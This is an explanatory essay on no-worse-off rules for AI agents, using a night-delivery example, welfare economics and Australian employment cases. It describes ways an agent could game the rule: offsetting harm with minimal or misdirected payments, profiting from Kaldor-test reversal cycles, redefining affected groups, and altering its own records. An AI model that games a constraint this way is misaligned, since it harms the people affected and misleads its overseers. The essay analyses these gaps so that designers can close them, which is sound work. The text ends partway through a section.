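# Harm followed by payment: how an agent can satisfy a no-worse-off rule while harming people, and how to write and check the rule

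## What a no-worse-off rule tests and how harm plus payment passes it

A no-worse-off rule permits an agent to take an action only if every party it affects ends up at least as well off as in a stated comparison situation, called the baseline. The agent may be a government, a company, or an AI system that drives, buys, schedules or writes code on someone's behalf. Economists have long used the idea to judge policies and markets, and AI researchers have adopted it to keep a system from reaching its goal by making other people worse off.

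A no-worse-off rule permits an agent to harm people and then pay them, which is often fair. But the agent can also pay late, pay too little, pay somebody else or only promise to pay, and still produce accounts in which nobody is worse off.

### The rule and its formula

The idea goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, defines a Pareto improvement as a change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody. The no-worse-off rule keeps the second half of that definition. If Wᵢ stands for the welfare of party i, an action passes when

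Wᵢ(after the action) ≥ Wᵢ(baseline), for every party i.

The inequality has to hold for each person separately, so an action fails if ten thousand people gain a great deal and one loses a little. The sign is "at least", so leaving someone exactly as well off as they were is enough. Economists also use a stricter variant in which every member of the population has to gain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains.

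Pareto efficiency is a different test from the no-worse-off rule, and it protects people much less. An outcome is efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies this test to AI systems, warns that it has nothing to do with fairness, since an outcome that is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else may be efficient. A no-worse-off rule would stop an agent from moving people into such an outcome from a better one, because it compares each of them with the baseline, but it protects them only from ending up below that baseline.

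*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of a guaranteed minimum can matter. It models each person's welfare as a linear function of an AI system's effects, so guaranteeing any person a minimum places one linear constraint on the designer's choice. One possible minimum is the welfare the person would have under a random model. Another lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the most welfare they could achieve. The most demanding sets everyone's minimum at the highest level the designer can secure for all of them at once. A system that just meets the first minimum could leave a person far below what the last would guarantee.

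### Why designers of AI agents want such a rule

Most ways of judging an action that helps some people and hurts others require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Pareto thought this could not be done. According to the HET Website's *The Paretian System*, he held that utility only represents the order of a person's own preferences, which leaves no common scale for comparing two people. A no-worse-off rule needs no such scale because it compares Ana after the action only with Ana in the baseline.

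A no-worse-off rule makes the job of designing an AI agent much easier because it doesn't require comparing welfare between people. An agent that adds up welfare must weigh one person's gains against another's losses, and whoever sets the weights makes a moral and political decision on behalf of everyone the agent will ever affect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* studies changes to how AI agents negotiate that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies. For example, a change might make conflict less damaging while the agents bargain as if the damage were unchanged. One similar advantage the agenda claims for these changes is that the agents need not first agree on what a fair deal would be.

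*Welfare Economics* observes that economists who concentrate on Pareto's criterion largely ignore equality and distribution. Economists also ran into a practical problem with the criterion in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once they had given up comparisons between people, they had only the Pareto principle to judge by, and they could not use it to judge most public policies because most hurt some group. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks responded with looser tests based on whether the winners could compensate the losers. An AI agent under a strict no-worse-off rule would have a worse version of this problem, because it may not act when the test fails. Nearly everything worth doing in a busy street or a shared database inconveniences someone. Allowing payment makes the rule workable, so a designer who adopts the rule will soon want to allow payment.

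AI safety researchers came to the idea through the problem of side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei, Olah and colleagues therefore considered penalising any change to the environment, but noted that change is a proxy for what people care about, which is harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They thought it would be better for the robot to understand other agents, including humans, and avoid harming their interests. They also thought that practical systems at the time were a long way from having a rich enough model of people to do this.

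If a rule protects the owner's interests rather than banning change, a robot that breaks a vase may still satisfy it by paying for a new one. A ban on change would forbid breaking the vase, because payment leaves it broken.

### Night deliveries on Ana and Ben's street

Suppose a firm owns a delivery agent, an AI system that plans routes and sends out vehicles. The agent can run deliveries at night, which would earn the firm 100. Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, live beside the loading bay, and each starts with a welfare of 50. The noise would lower Ana's welfare by 30, because she sleeps badly, and Ben's by 10. All figures are in the same unit of money, and the baseline is the street without night deliveries.

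| | Firm's gain | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No night deliveries (baseline) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Night deliveries, no payment | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Night deliveries, 30 to Ana and 10 to Ben | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Without payment, the deliveries fail the test because they leave Ana at 20 and Ben at 40, both below their original 50. A test of total gains would have passed them, since the firm's gain of 100 is more than the combined loss of 40. The agent can fix the failure with a compensating transfer, which is money, goods or services given to a harmed party to restore their position. If it pays Ana 30 and Ben 10, both are back at 50, the firm is still 60 ahead, and the rule is formally met. Giving the whole 40 to Ana would still fail the test, because Ben would remain at 40.

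In general, let hᵢ be the harm to party i and tᵢ the payment they receive. Their position is then Wᵢ(baseline) − hᵢ + tᵢ, and the rule requires this to be at least Wᵢ(baseline). The baseline cancels, leaving tᵢ ≥ hᵢ, so the agent must pay each party at least as much as it harms them. This assumes that harm and payment are on the same scale and that a unit of payment undoes a unit of harm, which is nearly true for a scratched car but much less clear for a year of broken sleep.

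The 30 in the example is Ana's willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which she would agree to bear the loss. Economists also value losses by willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to avoid the loss. The two can differ widely, if only because people cannot pay more than they have but can ask for any amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tests based on WTP tend to favour the rich, who can offer a lot for whatever they want. The baseline here is a quiet street, which Ana already has, so the payment that keeps her at 50 is her WTA. If the agent uses her WTP instead and it is lower, she ends below 50 and the agent's accounts do not show it.

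### Why the same transaction can be fair or an evasion

The arrangement in the third row of the table can be acceptable. Suppose the firm asked both neighbours beforehand, Ana named a price of 30 and Ben 10, each was free to refuse, the money arrived with the first van, and nobody else could hear the noise. A ban on night deliveries would then lose the firm 60 and leave neither neighbour better off. The rule does not settle whether the firm should keep all of that 60: any pair of payments passes if Ana gets at least 30, Ben gets at least 10 and the total is no more than 100. Payments of 31 and 11 would meet even the stricter variant in which everyone gains, and would still leave the firm 58.

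*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such an arrangement for software agents. An agent's operator locks up money before the agent acts. If the agent then deletes too much of a customer's database, it first restores what it can from a snapshot, and the locked money pays for the remaining loss. The design covers only harm that the parties can put a limit on and measure by agreed evidence, and it excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation. For the harm it covers, the design seems clearly better than having no recourse.

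The formula contains only people's final positions, not how they reached them. It counts Ana as 50 whether she struck a bargain or the agent woke her for a month and then wired her 30. Early work on side effects ran into this problem. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) gave a learning agent an extra reward at the end of its task that depended on how well others could fare from then on. In one version they capped the credit at the starting level, so the agent lost reward for leaving others worse off and earned nothing for leaving them better off. In Ana's case the term would be 20 if she ends at 20, and 50 if she ends at 50 or 70. They conceded that the best policy under this reward might still cause harm and then do just enough good to counterbalance it, a pattern known in this research as offsetting.

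A capable agent that maximises the firm's gain under the rule can be expected to pay only the minimum that passes, here exactly 30 and 10. This leaves Ana no margin if the agent underestimates her loss. If it puts her loss at 20, it pays her 20, records her at 50 and books 70 for the firm, while she is actually at 40. The agent also gains from anything that reduces the measured harm, whether or not the real harm shrinks too, such as a narrower list of neighbours, a more convenient measurement date, or a form that few people will fill in. Even without malice, an agent that sincerely holds the constraint and is told to make money has reason to look for the reading that lets it pay least, and its log entry can be the same whether the bargain was fair or a sham.

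A real dispute over night noise involved much that the table leaves out. In Santa Monica, California, residents had complained for more than a year about lots where the self-driving car company Waymo charges and services its vehicles around the clock. The City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) reports that on July 27 a court barred operations there between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. The court found that the residents' harm outweighed any harm to Waymo, which could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day. A no-worse-off rule is meant to spare its users this kind of weighing between parties. The mayor, whose city was a party to the case, went further and called residents' ability to sleep in their own homes "not negotiable". On that view, no payment would put Ana back at 50. Hall's *Court Rules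 for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) reported in September that a California court had overturned the order, so overnight work could resume while the nuisance claim went to trial.

### What the rule leaves open

Someone who writes "nobody may end up worse off" into an agent's instructions still has to settle nine things, and the agent can exploit any that the instructions don't specify.

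- Must the firm actually pay Ana and Ben, or is it enough that it could pay them out of its 100?
- Who counts as an affected party, given that, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) remarks of agreements between AI agents, a deal may serve those who sign it and harm others?
- Does each action have to pass by itself, or may a later benefit cancel an earlier harm?
- When does the agent measure the harm, and by what date must the money arrive?
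- In what currency may it pay, and are there losses, such as Ana's health, that neither money nor any other substitute can make good?
- By whose preferences does it judge the result, if the agent is able to persuade Ana that she never minded the noise?
- Does Ana have to agree before the first van arrives, or may the agent wake her and settle up afterwards?
- At what price does it settle, if months without sleep have left her ready to take less than 30?
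- On whose evidence does anyone decide that she is back at 50, when, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cautions, a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records?

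## Deciding whether the payment must be made

Economists distinguish potential compensation, which the gainers could pay out of their gains whether or not they do, from actual compensation, which reaches the harmed party. If a no-worse-off rule requires only potential compensation, the delivery agent can start the night deliveries, earn the firm 100, pay Ana and Ben nothing, and still pass, because the firm could have paid them the 40 they lost. Such a rule guarantees no one a minimum level of welfare, since it allows any loss as long as somebody else gains more.

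### Why economists settled for possible payment

The idea came out of an argument about the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod used the repeal to challenge Lionel Robbins, who shared Pareto's objection to comparing welfare between people. According to *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins thought unwarranted. Harrod said that without such comparisons, economists could not recommend any policy.

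Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that economists could do without the comparison. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his argument that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered. He called the decision whether to pay the landlords "a political question". Under the Kaldor test, a change passes if the gainers could afterwards compensate the losers and still gain.

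Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, reached the same position for a practical reason. Almost any change in economic policy moves prices, which helps one side of the market and hurts the other, so no simple reform leaves everyone unharmed. Hicks therefore accepted any reform whose gains could compensate the losers and still leave a net advantage. He was uneasy about the results, writing that governments had usually pushed such reforms through without compensating anyone and that progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He urged economists to consider some measure of compensation with every reform, but he did not think it should always be given.

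A second test also bears Hicks's name. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) traces it to a 1940 paper. A change passes the Hicks test if, before it happens, the losers could not pay the gainers to give it up and still be better off than they would be after the change.

The unpaid night deliveries pass the Hicks test as well as the Kaldor test. To stop the deliveries before they begin, Ana and Ben would have to offer the firm 100, which is more than the 40 they would lose from the noise. They may not even be able to offer 40. The Kaldor test usually measures the losers' loss by their willingness to accept, but the Hicks test measures it by their willingness to pay, so the Hicks test is easier to pass when the neighbours are poor.

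The gainer's wealth also matters. Lozada (2021), in a rough draft on these tests, points out that a theft passes them if the thief is rich enough to have paid the victim's price and still come out ahead, but fails if the thief is too poor to pay it. An agent that works for a rich owner could take Ana's parking space every night on these grounds.

Kaldor could leave payment to the politicians because his test was advice, and a government still had to decide what to do. A delivery agent runs the test and then acts on the result, so unless the rule makes somebody responsible for paying, nobody considers whether the people harmed should be paid. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) report that Pareto argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody carries it out, although economists have sometimes credited him with an early version of the Kaldor and Hicks tests,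 which do not require payment.

### How an agent can profit from going back and forth

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the Kaldor test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. His example had two people and two goods, and the change increased the total amount of one good while reducing the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Person 1's utility from the goods x and y is 2x + y, and person 2's is x + 2y, so person 1 values x more than y and person 2 values y more than x. In the table, (3, 2) means three units of x and two of y.

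| | Person 1 holds | Person 2 holds | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 2 and 7 |
| State B | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 6 and 4 |
| B's goods, redistributed | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 and 8 |
| A's goods, redistributed | (3.5, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 7 and 4.5 |

A move from A to B takes person 1 from 2 to 6 and person 2 from 7 to 4. The move passes because person 1 could then hand over two units of y, which would leave person 1 at 4 and person 2 at 8, both better off than in A. The move back from B to A also passes, because person 2 could then hand over 2.5 units of x, which would leave person 1 at 7 and person 2 at 4.5, both better off than in B. Scitovsky called such a result absurd.

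This happens because, as Just and colleagues explain, the Kaldor test compares the one distribution that people actually have with every possible distribution of the goods they would have after the change. Each state therefore looks better when judged from the other state than it does to the people living in it.

An agent can profit from this. The calculation below uses the same invented numbers but is not Scitovsky's. Suppose the agent moves the two people from A to B without paying anyone, then moves them back and keeps 0.1 units of x from each. Person 1 now has (0.9, 0), worth 1.8, and person 2 has (2.9, 2), worth 6.9. The return still passes the Kaldor test, because person 2 could give 2.5 units of x to person 1, leaving them with 6.8 and 4.4, more than the 6 and 4 they had in B. Both moves therefore pass, but both people end up below the 2 and 7 they began with, and the agent has 0.2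 units of x.

If state B remains available on the same terms, the agent can repeat the trip. The first four round trips satisfy the rule and leave person 1 at 1.2, person 2 at 6.6 and the agent with 0.8 of x. The fifth return fails only because the agent has taken so much that the remaining goods could at most match what the two people have in B.

Actual payment stops the cycle. If person 1 hands over the two units of y after the first move, the two people are at 4 and 8. Going back would be justified only if A's goods could improve on that. Keeping person 1 at 4 takes two units of x, which leaves person 2 with (2, 2), worth only 6, so going back is not justified. Just and colleagues state the general result that no reversal occurs if the gainers actually pay.

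### Repairs that leave the payment hypothetical

Scitovsky proposed that a change should have to pass both the Kaldor test and the Hicks test. This double test blocks the cycle above. Before the move from A to B, person 2 could have offered 2.5 units of x to person 1 to give up the move, and both would have preferred that to B, so the move fails the Hicks test. The double test prevents a contradiction in the economist's rankings, but it doesn't require anyone to pay Ana, because the night deliveries pass both tests without any payment.

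The double test does not prevent every contradiction, either. In 1955 William Gorman showed that each change in a series can pass the test even though the overall change does not, as the HET Website explains. Here is such a series, again with invented numbers and the same two people.

| | Person 1 holds | Person 2 holds | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 2 and 7 |
| After the first change | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 and 8 |
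| After the second change | (2, 4) | (0, 1) | 8 and 2 |
| After the third change | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 8 and 4 |

The first and third changes hurt nobody. The second hurts person 2 badly, but person 1 could compensate them with three units of y and still be at 5, above the previous 4. Person 2 could not have persuaded person 1 beforehand to forgo the change, because matching the 8 that person 1 gets from it would have taken everything person 2 had. So all three changes pass the double test. There are as many goods at the end as at the start, but person 1 has three more units of x, all from person 2. If the agent had proposed that transfer directly, it would have failed the test, because person 1 could compensate person 2 only by giving everything back. Lozada cites a worse case, due to Bruce Chapman, in which three contracts each pass but together leave everyone worse off than at the start.

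In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed comparing all the possible distributions in both situations. The new situation is better only if, however well off one person is, the others could be better off than the old situation would allow. Gravel (2001), in *On the difficulty of combining actual and potential criteria*, found that the inconsistencies disappear only under a condition like this, in which the range of outcomes people could reach in one situation contains the whole range they could reach in the other. Many ordinary choices, including the choice between A and B, don't meet this condition, and even when a choice does, the payment is still hypothetical.

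Ian Little objected to this in 1950. He doubted that many people in England would say a change had made the community wealthier if it made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could overcompensate the poor, but they did not. He wanted a further condition, that the change should not make the distribution of wealth worse. Just and colleagues also note that a rule for ranking distributions removes the ambiguity when a test cannot choose between two states. But someone would have to write that ranking into the agent, and designers adopt a no-worse-off rule partly to avoid making such judgements. Little's condition also protects the distribution of wealth rather than each individual, so if Ana and Ben are richer than the firm's owners, the agent may be able to wake them without paying them.

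Most agents will work with sums of money instead of x and y. The usual way to apply the Kaldor test is then to add up what economists call compensating variations. A gainer's compensating variation is the most they could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. A loser's is their willingness to accept, counted as a negative. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total does not guarantee that the gainers could pay the losers and have something left, though it is easy to assume that it does.

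The same two people can illustrate why. Suppose the agent starts from A and gives person 1 (4, 1), leaving person 2 with (0, 1), so that their utilities are 9 and 2. Person 1 now holds both goods and values a unit of x as much as two units of y, so one unit of x trades for two of y. At that rate, person 1 could give up goods worth 7 units of y before falling back to the original utility of 2, and person 2 would need only 2.5 more units of y to get back to 7. The difference is a surplus of 4.5 units of y, but person 2 can't be compensated this way, because person 2 would then hold 3.5 units of y and only two exist. The only way to restore person 2 is to return everything the agent took, which leaves no gain.

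Boadway's own example also kept the total goods fixed, and the sum was positive for the reverse change as well. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later found that this generally happens when relative prices change and people switch between goods in response. Adding up the money doesn't cause this problem when relative prices stay the same. One firm's night deliveries will hardly affect prices. An agent that rents most of the loading bays in a city may well change them, and its designers should not take a positive total in its accounts as proof that it could have paid.

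### How far the defence of these tests goes

Just and colleagues think critics have made too much of reversals. They show that if what the economy can produce stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people buy less of as they become richer. If what the economy can produce changes, a reversal requires that it become able to produce more of some things and less of others. New technology and public works usually just add to what is possible. When they also reduce how much of some things the economy can produce, Just and colleagues say an analyst should consider the whole range of available projects, not only two.

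This seems right for a government comparing roads and bridges. It is less reassuring for the designer of an AI agent. People who propose bridges don't usually look for a pair of bridges that they can build and demolish at a profit, but an agent told to make money within the rule has a reason to. Such pairs can therefore be common among the agent's decisions even if they are rare among ordinary ones.

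Lozada shows that a change can pass the Kaldor test and leave everyone worse off even when it increases the total amount of goods. Suppose again that people start in A, and that the agent produces an extra half unit of y but leaves person 1 with (0, 1.5) and person 2 with (4, 1). Their utilities fall from 2 and 7 to 1.5 and 6. The new total could still be shared out so that nobody lost. The change therefore passes if the test is whether some redistribution would benefit everyone, but fails if someone must first gain from the change and be able to pay the losers. These two versions of the test are easy to confuse in words, so anyone who uses either should say which one they mean.

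In 1941 Hicks offered another defence of the test. He argued that if a society follows it consistently, people who lose from one change will gain from others, and in the long run everyone is likely to be better off. Little replied that nothing guarantees this. The defence is even weaker for an agent that serves a single owner. Ana can lose from the night deliveries, the new charging station and the wider gate, while the firm gains each time. Her losses could even out only if the agent's decisions helped her about as often as they hurt her, and the agent has no instruction to ensure that.

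Hicks also described a "hard-boiled attitude", on which the losers should have allowed for the risk. He thought this was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions, but that treating it as decisive everywhere would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency. Somebody who buys a house beside a busy loading bay at a discount has perhaps already had some compensation, but Ana's street was quiet when she moved there.

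### What the losers from trade received

Kaldor's example was free trade, and economists have since measured how some of its losers fared. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 by how exposed their industries were to Chinese imports. Where exposure rose more, unemployment rose, fewer people took part in the labour force and wages fell, while government payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and healthcare rose sharply. These payments are the closest thing to compensation that many of the losers got, although they came through general programmes and not from the people who had gained from trade.

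Hanson told a reporter, in a story carried by the broadcaster GPB, that government transfers offset only about 15% of the total income lost. At that rate, Ana would get 4.5 for her loss of 30 and end up at 24.5.

Cheaper goods made up some of the difference. But *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that average real income had fallen in a substantial fraction of local labour markets, even on generous estimates of consumers' gains. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of that work by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, puts the share of the US population with a net loss at 6.3%. The effects were still present a decade after the shock peaked in 2010.

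Other economists dispute the size of these effects. *You Autor Know*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that the estimates tend to shrink by more than half once researchers correct problems in the original analyses. If the income loss were half as large and the transfers were unchanged, the transfers would still have covered only about 30% of the loss.

Trade with China may well have passed the Kaldor test, even though it hurt some places. Hanson said in an interview about the 2021 paper that nothing in it challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product, and Autor and colleagues are mainly concerned with what governments should do for those places. Elected governments could have taxed the gains and paid the losers in full, but they did not. A designer who expects an AI agent to pay voluntarily, when its instructions reward it for keeping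 the money, is expecting it to do what governments did not do under much better conditions.

### What it costs to require payment

The rule should say that an action passes only if every harmed party actually receives enough to restore their position. "The agent must be able to compensate" is too weak, and so is "the agent must undertake to compensate", since an agent can break a promise. In the running example, the stronger wording costs the firm 40, and the night deliveries still go ahead.

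A strict rule can also stop worthwhile activities, because paying people is itself expensive. Hicks recognised that nearly every method of compensation, such as rearranging taxes, affects production. He expected economists to reject many reforms with small gains once they counted that cost. Suppose the firm spends 5 per neighbour to find them, assess their loss and send the money. With two neighbours this comes to 10, and the firm keeps 50. If 400 people each lost 0.1 instead, for the same total harm of 40, the administration alone would cost 2,000, and a strict rule would stop deliveries that are worth 100.

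The obvious solution is to exempt very small losses, but this gives the agent a reason to divide a large harm into exempt pieces, for instance by treating each van that passes Ana's window as a separate action. The exemption therefore needs a cap on each person's total exempt losses from all the agent's actions over a month or a year. The agent then has to keep a running total for each of the 400 people, which costs something, though less than paying them all.

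## Deciding whose losses may be set against whose gains

An agent that must actually pay can still pay the wrong person. Suppose the delivery agent runs the night deliveries, then gives Ben 45 and Ana nothing. Ben rises from 40 to 85, and Ana stays at 20. Together the two neighbours had 100 before the deliveries and now have 105, so a check on the neighbours as a group shows a gain of 5, although Ana has lost 30.

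If the no-worse-off rule tests each person separately, it forbids setting one person's loss against another's gain. Each person then has an individual account, which counts only what reaches that person. A designer who treats a group as one party, for instance by writing "local residents must not be worse off", creates a pooled account, in which one person's gain can cancel another's loss.

A pooled account lets the agent raise the total wherever that is cheapest, so the agent can have a reason to favour Ben even though his 45 is more than the 40 it would cost to pay both neighbours properly. If Ben often shops online, free delivery might be worth 45 to him and cost the firm only 15, because its vans already stop outside his house. The firm then keeps 85 instead of 60. A pooled account therefore encourages the agent to leave out people with heavy losses that only cash can make good, because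 they are expensive to compensate.

### Three ways to reward an agent for considering others

The reward term that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added to make their agents consider others has several versions. Three of them combine people differently:

- The sum adds up everyone's final value.
- The capped sum does the same, but counts each person at no more than their starting value.
- The worst-off value is the final value of whoever ends up lowest.

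The original formulas also allow for uncertainty about what people value and for giving people different weights. Without those complications, the terms for Ana and Ben are as follows.

| | Ana and Ben | Sum | Capped sum | Worst-off value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No night deliveries | 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Deliveries, no payment | 20 and 40 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Deliveries, 45 to Ben | 20 and 85 | 105 | 70 | 20 |
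| Deliveries, 30 to Ana and 10 to Ben | 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The plain sum ranks the payment to Ben above the one that restores both neighbours. It permits any harm that gains elsewhere outweigh. The capped sum does not count Ben's welfare above 50, so it falls by the 30 that Ana has lost. The worst-off value also falls by 30, but only because Ana ends up worst off. Had she started at 90, the noise would have brought her down to 60, and once the agent had paid Ben his 10, the lowest value would have been 50, as before. The worst-off value therefore permits harm to anyone who stays better off than somebody else.

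Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrated the difference in a small simulated world, where an agent played with a doll and then left it somewhere for others. When rewarded for the sum, the agent moved the doll closer to most of the others. When rewarded for the worst case, it minimised the distance to whoever was furthest away. When rewarded for the capped sum, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others.

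The cap protects Ana only if the agent estimates her welfare separately, but the formulas also allow one estimate to cover several people. A joint estimate for the two neighbours starts at 100 and ends at 105 after the payment to Ben. The cap counts this as 100, so Ana's loss does not show. The researchers conceded that their agent might offset a harm with just enough good to cancel it. Such an agent has to direct that good to Ana if the estimates are separate, but can give it to Ben if the estimate is joint.

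Even a well-designed term of this kind is weaker than a constraint. A constraint rules out an option however profitable it is, but a large enough gain outweighs a penalty of any fixed weight. Suppose the agent maximises the firm's gain plus w times the capped sum. Unpaid deliveries then score 100 + 60w, properly paid ones 60 + 100w, and no deliveries 100w. If w is 0.5, the scores are 130, 110 and 50, so the agent wakes both neighbours and pays nothing. It prefers to pay only when w is above 1. If it cannot pay them, it stays off the street only when w is above 2.5, and if the deliveries earned 1,000 instead of 100, w would have to be above 25.

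Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found such a threshold in an experiment with two agents that needed the same key. Keeping the key spared the first agent a loss of 1 and caused the second a loss of 90. The first agent returned the key only when the weight on the second agent's reward was above about 0.011, or 1/90. Weights also affect who bears a loss. In another example, a high weight on a garden's owner led the agent to fence the garden, which forced a third party to take a longer route.

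The weights also have to put everybody's welfare on a common scale, and suitable weights may be hard to find. Dividing each person's cost by the range of costs that person could face across the available options can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two options cost a pair of people (2, 4) and (4, 2), and a third costs them (3, 3). Each person's costs vary by 2, so the first two options tie with a total of 3. If the third option instead costs (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and the first option has a lower total than the second, 4/3 against 5/3, although the costs of those two options haven't changed. An agent that draws up its own list of options could therefore decide who loses by adding an option it will never use. Individual constraints avoid this because they compare each person's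 welfare only with that same person's welfare under a different outcome.

### Hiding a loss inside a group

An agent can fail to make up Ana's loss even if it uses no formula for adding up welfare. For example, it might pay each neighbour the average loss of 20. The payments equal the total loss and bring the average neighbour back to 50, but they leave Ana at 40 and Ben at 60. A test based on a typical resident can be worse. If nine people on a street of ten sleep at the back and hear nothing, the typical resident loses nothing, so under this test the agent owes nothing to the one who sleeps at the front.

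Paying a representative has a similar effect. The agent could send 40 to a residents' association or a landlord and record that it had compensated the residents. If the association spends the money on flower beds, Ana is still at about 20. Representatives can negotiate and handle the money, but the rule should credit the agent only with what Ana herself receives.

The agent can also choose the group after it knows the results. Suppose a café across the road gains 40 from drivers who stop for coffee. If the agent now defines "the neighbourhood" to include the café, gains and losses cancel and it owes nobody anything. With individual accounts, adding the café doesn't reduce what the agent owes, but the agent can still avoid compensating Ana by leaving her out, for instance by counting only homes within a distance that excludes hers. The designer should therefore fix the list of affected people,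 or the method for drawing it up, before the agent acts. People later found to have been harmed should be able to join the list, and the agent should not be able to remove anyone.

A payment can go to the right person and still be useless to her. If the firm gives Ana free deliveries that would be worth 30 to a regular customer, but she never orders anything, they are worth nothing to her. The agent should value a benefit by what it is worth to the person who gets it.

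### How Australian law counts each employee

Disputes over an Australian employment law have involved several of these problems. An enterprise agreement sets pay and conditions at a particular business in place of the industry's legal minimum, known as the modern award. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, can normally approve an agreement only if each employee would be better off overall than under the award. This "better off overall test" uses the award as its baseline and is stricter than a no-worse-off rule, because matching the award is not enough.

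In 2015 the Fair Work Commission approved an agreement for the supermarket chain Coles that offered a higher hourly rate than the award but smaller supplements for evenings, weekends and public holidays. Duncan Hart, a Coles employee, appealed. In *Hart v Coles*, the Fair Work Commission (2016) looked at actual rosters from two stores. Hart's side had picked seven employees who appeared to be among the worst affected. These seven, and Hart himself on two different rosters, stood to lose between $142 and $3,506 a year in base wages.

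Coles replied that other benefits made up for the losses. These included leave for blood donors and military reservists, which Coles valued by assuming that employees would use half of it. The Commission said that some people cannot give blood and others choose not to, and thought that any valuation should assume much less than 10% use. An expert for Coles also valued less tangible benefits, such as more control over working hours, at between $1,429 and $7,238 a year for the people in the sample. The Commission called these values excessive. Even the expert's figure was smaller than the loss in wages for two of the nine rosters.

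The Commission did not find that most employees would lose, and it warned against assuming that all would. People who worked mainly on weekdays may well have gained. But the law required each employee to be better off, so their gains could not offset other employees' losses. The Commission suggested that Coles could top up the wages of people who worked many evenings and weekends, so that nobody would earn less than the award in a pay period. Hart (2016), in *Coles rebuffs Fair Work call for penalty rates*, reported that the company refused. The union that signed the agreement defended it alongside Coles, which is a good reason not to treat a representative's approval as proof that every member is better off.

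The Fair Work Commission's *Loaded Rates Agreements* (2018) confirms that the appeal overturned the approval and sets out how to test similar agreements. The Commission may test a class of employees instead of each member, but this is useful only if the agreement affects them all in much the same way, and evidence about an individual can defeat the assumption that they fare as the class does. An employer cannot have a clause on weekend work ignored just by claiming not to use it. The law does allow some individuals to be sacrificed in exceptional circumstances, such as a plan to rescue a business from a short-term crisis, when the Commission may approve an agreement that fails the test if this is not contrary to the public interest.

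Parliament loosened the test in 2022. According to the law firm LegalVision, the Commission now considers only reasonably foreseeable patterns of work and no longer has to examine hypothetical rosters. The employers' association Ai Group says the changes apply to agreements made on or after 6 June 2023. The changes did not let one employee's gains offset another's losses. The current wording, quoted in the Fair Work Commission's *Aldi Foods Pty Limited As General Partner Of Aldi Stores* (2025), still refers to "each award covered employee, and each reasonably foreseeable employee".

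That case concerned part-time warehouse workers at three sites of the supermarket chain Aldi. The Commission let a better rate for some hours offset a worse rate for other hours worked by the same person. In one example, a worker earned $218.18 instead of $217.35 for a shift of seven and a half hours, a gain of 83 cents. In a later decision, the Fair Work Commission (2026) was still concerned that these workers would not be better off overall, because their hours were so unpredictable, and it considered amending the agreements to fix this. The decisions show the Commission applying the test to one subgroup at a time, but they should not be treated as settled law because Aldi appealed against both, as FairWorkMate's *Aldi Foods Pty Limited As General Partner Of Aldi Stores* (2026) notes.

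### Whether helping one person cancels a harm to another

A law can require individual accounts. It is harder to say whether Ana would have a moral complaint without such a law, and philosophers have debated a version of this question about carbon offsets. A person who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays for an equal reduction elsewhere seems to add nothing to the atmosphere, if that reduction actually happens. The philosopher John Broome has defended offsetting as a way for individuals to avoid doing harm.

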